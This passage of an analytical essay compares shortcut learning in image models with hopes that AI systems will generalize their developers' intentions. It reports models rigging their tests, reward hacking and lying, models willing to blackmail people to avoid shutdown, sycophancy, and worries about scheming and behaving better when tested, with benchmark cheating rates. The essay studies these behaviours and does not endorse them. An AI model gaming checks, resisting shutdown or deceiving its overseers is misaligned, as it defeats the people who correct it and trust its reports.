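The same study also covers factory inspection, where programs learn what undamaged products look like and flag anything unusual. One simple program compared each new picture with stored pictures of good products. It missed 4% of defects at first and 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, because it had relied on fine grain that the old method left behind. PatchCore, a more sophisticated program built on a pretrained network, also got worse, but by less.

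The case is weak evidence about scale because the researchers simulated this change rather than observing it in a factory, and because the simple program isn't a neural network. But it shows how a routine software update can expose a shortcut that an ordinary test missed. Blurring the pictures slightly before inspection prevented most of the loss in both programs.

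## The parallel with hopes for aligned generalization

Researchers could expose the shortcuts in medical models because someone eventually learned which patients were ill. Developers of general-purpose AI systems often have no correct answers to check against. They hope for *aligned generalization*, meaning that a system behaves as they intended even in situations its training didn't cover. Some researchers expect this to get easier as models grow, for reasons similar to those for expecting networks to stop relying on background cues such as grass.

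### Three versions of the hope

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) asks what would happen if developers kept adding data and computing power. A network that predicts the world well has to predict people, so it needs some model of what they want. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would also contain that information, but in a form that would be hard to pick out. Wentworth expected networks to store it more simply, as some already do with trees, which they detect with a single neuron or a combination of a few. He thinks this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops details such as the pattern of the bark. Real networks can't track every detail, so they have to rely on such summaries.

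Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that a network would end up with a simple internal model of human values. Developers would then train the network further on data about what people want, and it could score well by using that model. He gave this second stage a 10% to 20% chance of working if the first did, and the whole path about a 10% chance.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more confident. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) replies to a worry about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report on the subject that a schemer could have almost any goal and still score well in training, whereas other systems would need fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training might well produce one.

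Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize at all. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalized to sums it hadn't seen, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples get most other sums wrong. They added that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones. They also drew the parallel with image classification themselves, citing Miller and colleagues' comparison of more than 3,000 models as evidence that good performance carries over to unfamiliar data.

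Their objection to counting is sound, because we can't tell from the number of bad solutions which solution training will find. But research on shortcuts shows that training doesn't always find the solution developers want. Addition, also Branwen's main example, is a favourable case because the intended rule is simple. The network that told stars from moons by their position learned a simple rule instead of the intended one. The results of Miller and colleagues also offer only limited reassurance, because accuracy on unfamiliar images was predictable but lower, and Salaudeen and colleagues later found large sets of images on which the better models tended to do worse.

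Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave newer evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Developers had greatly expanded *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whichever of a system's attempts earn a high score, called the reward. Some of the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigged the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Anthropic then measured progress with automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than its predecessors from May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November.

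Leike credits deliberate corrections rather than scale. For example, some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote training examples and practice scenarios aimed at this kind of behaviour and adjusted the reward. The rate in its tests then fell to essentially zero. Leike says aligning systems much more capable than people remains unsolved.

The strong claim about shortcuts is that scale solves the problem without anyone attending to the data. None of these writers defends the same claim about alignment, though Wentworth considers it and gives it low odds. The weak claim has more support when applied to alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but that they aren't improving enough to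 match the higher stakes.

### Understanding intentions and acting on them

Optimists and critics largely agree that capable models will understand what people want. In an earlier essay, *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope argued that values can't be very complex, since children learn them within a few years. They thought an AI that learned morality early would want to stay moral as it became more powerful. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) accepts that a smart AI will find human values easy to learn, but denies that it will therefore adopt them. A system with quite different goals could use the same knowledge to get a high score in training.

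The two hopes differ because training corrects false beliefs more reliably than it corrects wrong aims. A false belief about people makes a model's predictions worse, so training corrects it. A model with the wrong aim may predict just as well as one with the right aim, and training corrects the aim only if it leads to behaviour that scores badly.

Recent models can understand what users want and still not do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR, which tests advanced AI, found that the systems could recognize that users didn't want this, and that they disavowed cheating when asked. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their written reasoning. These systems resemble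 the Waterbirds networks that could recognize a bird but still relied on the background. The comparison isn't exact, since a model might disavow cheating only because it has learned that this is the expected answer.

Evan Hubinger (2025), who works at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned. His central worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is whether models behave well for the right reasons, because only then can we expect them to behave well where nobody can check. Behaving well for the right reasons resembles using a core feature rather than a shortcut that happens to give the right answer.

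In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from each of three sources:

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Larger-scale pretraining alone | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model learned to imitate | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power | 20–25% |

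He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because pretrained models have remained predictors, without aims of their own, even after a great deal of scaling. This gives the optimists some support. He still worries most about long tasks, and says developers have trained models too little on them to learn whether he is right.

### The two arguments side by side

Branwen argued that superficial rules make more and more errors as the data grow, until the simplest rule that predicts accurately is the intended one. The table applies the same argument to an assistant that learns from people's ratings of its answers, where the superficial rule is to give answers that please the rater.

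| What the argument needs | Recognizing cows | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the intended rule | It can detect a cow's shape | It can work out what the user needs |
| The superficial rule sometimes fails in training | Some cows stand on sand | Some pleasing answers are wrong or useless |
| The model can't simply memorize the failures | New exceptions keep appearing | Users and tasks keep varying |
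| The training signal favours the intended rule | The label is "cow" wherever the cow stands | Raters prefer the useful answer |
| The model uses the intended rule afterwards | Shape outweighs background | The assistant is useful even when nobody checks |

The first requirement is easier to meet for a modern assistant than it was for most image networks, since language models learn a lot about people in pretraining. The third is less certain to be met, because post-training often teaches a behaviour with a few hundred examples. Murray and colleagues found that accidental patterns learned from such examples can survive later reinforcement learning.

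The two cases differ most in how reliably the training signal favours the intended rule. A photograph of a cow on sand still has the correct label, so this kind of exception pushes the network to rely on the animal's shape. Raters may mistake a pleasing but wrong answer for a good one, so some exceptions reinforce the wrong rule.

### The agent that went right

A video-game experiment shows what can happen when the reward is correct but the training contains no exceptions to a spurious correlation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The agent gets a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the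 end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent trained on a reward R still acts capably in a new environment, but it gets a low reward because it appears to pursue a different reward, R′. In CoinRun, R is reaching the coin and R′ is moving right. An agent that missed the coin because it kept falling into pits would be showing a lack of ability instead.

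*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, so an agent would often come across the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The 100,000 levels had varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. From that variety, the agent learned to cope with new obstacles but not what to aim for. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more such levels helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

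Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. They first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Some exceptions are apparently too mild to make the shortcut fail often, just as a cow on dry grass does little to weaken the link between cows and pasture.

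They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training on more yellow lines could not have shown whether the developers cared about the colour or the shape.

If exceptions are rare, developers can make the agent practise them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that choose levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that heads for the corner where the cheese usually is does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select more of those levels. This reduced the failure in some cases. But the methods need some levels where the cheese is not in the usual corner, and the reward must be correct on those levels.

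All these experiments changed the levels rather than the size of the network, so they are better evidence about data diversity than about model size.

### When raters reward the wrong thing

Training on ratings can fail even when the data contains plenty of exceptions. Suppose an assistant often has to choose between an accurate answer that the user won't like and a flattering one that is wrong. In 80% of these cases, the raters can check the facts, and only 10% of raters prefer the flattering answer. In the other 20%, they can't, and 70% prefer the flattering answer.

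Developers commonly train a *reward model* to score answers so that the gap between two scores matches the raters' preferences:

score gap = ln(q / (1 − q)),

where q is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. The flattering answer therefore scores 2.20 lower than the accurate one where raters can check, and 0.85 higher where they can't. Collecting more ratings makes both numbers more precise, but the flattering answer still wins where raters can't check. This is the same problem as the background that predicted the label 95% of the time when the shape managed only 90%.

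Extra capacity can make matters worse. A small model that can't tell the two kinds of case apart learns only that 22% of raters prefer flattery overall, so it always gives the accurate answer. A larger model learns to flatter exactly where raters can't check:

| Model | Accurate answers | Raters who prefer the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 78% |
| Larger | 80% | 86% |

The larger model is better by the measure used in training. It has learned a more accurate rule, as Branwen would predict, but the rule describes what raters prefer rather than what helps users.

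Wentworth saw this problem and wrote that any data about what people want is at best a proxy for their values. His hopeful scenario requires data good enough to point the model toward human values but too noisy for it to learn how the data were collected. He warned that this window of data quality "may not even exist". If it does, better data or a more capable model could move a system out of it, so by this part of his argument, scale might hurt alignment.

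Studies of sycophancy suggest the problem is real. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models questions from users who had first described themselves and their views. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that matched the user's views. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and natural language processing research. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that sycophancy also increased with size in models of up to 540 billion parameters. Their models agreed with false sums when the user did, although they could recognize the sums as false when the user gave no opinion.

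But raters can't be the only cause, because Perez and colleagues found similar flattery in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback. In ordinary text, people's statements usually fit what they have already said about themselves, so a model that predicts text better may flatter more. Further training on feedback didn't remove the flattery.

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning on artificial examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer. This is similar to balancing the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, and it worked without a larger model.

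The problem later appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Leike's audits show that broad measures of alignment have improved since then, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement concerns flattery, or whether larger models still flatter more than smaller ones given the same training.

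### How often recent models cheat

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for cheating of the kind METR described, in which a system exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public comparison of such behaviour on 1 December 2026. It tests models in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

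| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. These models differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning and how hard their developers worked to prevent cheating, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. But it shows that one capable model from late 2026 may still cheat in most of the runs while another hardly cheats at all.

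TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training. If the reward depends only on passing a check, a model may find a way to pass without doing the task. The check then has the same role as raters who can't verify an answer. Adding more tasks with the same flawed checks gives the model more practice at cheating.

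Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent with a 0.8% rate met 100 of them, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. But the scenarios test for cheating, so ordinary work may offer fewer or less tempting opportunities to cheat.

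Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies tasks with realistic opportunities to skip a verification step or infer the answer from nearby data. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. MIRI cites Thaman's finding that in 72% of the cheating episodes the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning. Thaman thinks models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If so, some cheating comes from misunderstanding what the user wanted, and better understanding might reduce it.

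*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* compares two model sizes more directly. Researchers fine-tuned models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, then tested them on tasks where it would do serious harm. Successful cheating on the serious tasks rose from 28% to 78%, and the cheating generalized more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. This is only one pair of models, and the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, but the result suggests that a more capable model can also generalize an unwanted lesson more widely.

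### Where the two cases differ

Some differences favour the optimists. An image network usually had to learn the core feature from the same biased photographs that taught it the shortcut. A language model learns a great deal about what people want from text before anyone trains it to be an assistant, and later training can build on that knowledge. On the Waterbirds image benchmark, for example, retraining only the last layer greatly improved accuracy in the worst group because the network had already learned to recognize the birds.

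Developers can also keep correcting a model after they discover a fault. Leike's main lesson from 2025 is that simple corrections work very well. Critics who imagine a single training run followed by an irreversible release overlook this. But Leike adds that it would be just as easy to push a model toward malicious behaviour, so the ability to correct a model doesn't guarantee good results.

Such corrections depend on someone recognizing the fault. The researchers who retrained the last layer knew which birds stood on the wrong background. For intentions, there is often no agreed set of test questions with right answers. Reasonable people who agree on whether an animal is a cow may still disagree about when an assistant should refuse a request. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify exactly when.

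Hubinger expects this to become much harder when systems do things that people can't follow. For now, a person can usually read a record of what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. Leike shares the concern and compares the future task to improving a score on a test that developers can't look at and don't fully trust. Both want AI systems to help with the research needed to solve this problem, but Hubinger warns that those systems would have to be aligned first.

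Another difference is that a language model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas an image classifier can't tell from a photograph of a cow on a beach that it is being tested. Hubinger saw signs that models were getting better at detecting artificial scenarios. He also argues that as models improve, training may favour characters that are better at hiding bad aims.

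Leike reports evidence that test awareness had only a minor effect on the progress of 2025. Anthropic found a dataset that had increased Opus 4.5's test awareness, and removed it. The resulting model showed much less test awareness and behaved better. If good behaviour had depended mainly on test awareness, removing the dataset should have made the model's behaviour worse. But this is one result from one company's model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies.

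If developers keep changing a model until it passes their audits, passing can become a proxy for good behaviour, and they may select for behaviour that only looks good. Wentworth expected this to be the main way alignment by default would fail. He called it deception, though he thought it could happen without any intention to deceive.

Developers may be able to look inside the model instead. Hubinger argues that a more capable model might be better at acting aligned in a test, but not obviously better at doing so without thinking about it. He thinks researchers could detect those thoughts. Image researchers had some success with this approach when they found and removed the parts of CLIP that responded to written text. But in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares warns that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding what goes on inside it.

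### What the analogy can show

Few researchers wrote that they were confident scale would remove shortcuts, and the weaker expectation, that larger models and datasets would reduce reliance on them, was often right. So this history isn't an example of a whole field making the same mistake before, which would have been strong evidence against the present hope for aligned generalization.

Belrose and Pope compare scheming with overfitting, a case in which large networks succeeded where pessimists expected them to fail. Shortcuts are a less reassuring precedent from the same technology. They are also the closer comparison, because they concern circumstances that the training data didn't cover, as aligned generalization does by definition, whereas overfitting concerns new examples from the same source. However, neither case involves a system that can recognize a test.

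The analogy should change anyone's overall estimate only a little. Suppose someone gives the hope for aligned generalization a 50% chance of succeeding. If persistent shortcuts in image models were twice as likely in a world where the hope fails as in one where it succeeds, the estimate should fall to 33%. But there's little reason to think the ratio is that large. Waterbirds networks rely on backgrounds because most of their training images show birds on matching backgrounds, and they would presumably do so in either world.

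The analogy is much more useful for testing the argument that models will learn good intentions rather than superficial behaviour simply because data and capacity grow. That argument relies on a principle that has already failed in simpler settings, where researchers knew the right answer to every example. Defending it would require evidence that raters and automated checks penalize the superficial behaviour often enough, including on tasks that people find hard to judge. Experiments with cows and birds can't provide that evidence, because their labels were correct from the start.
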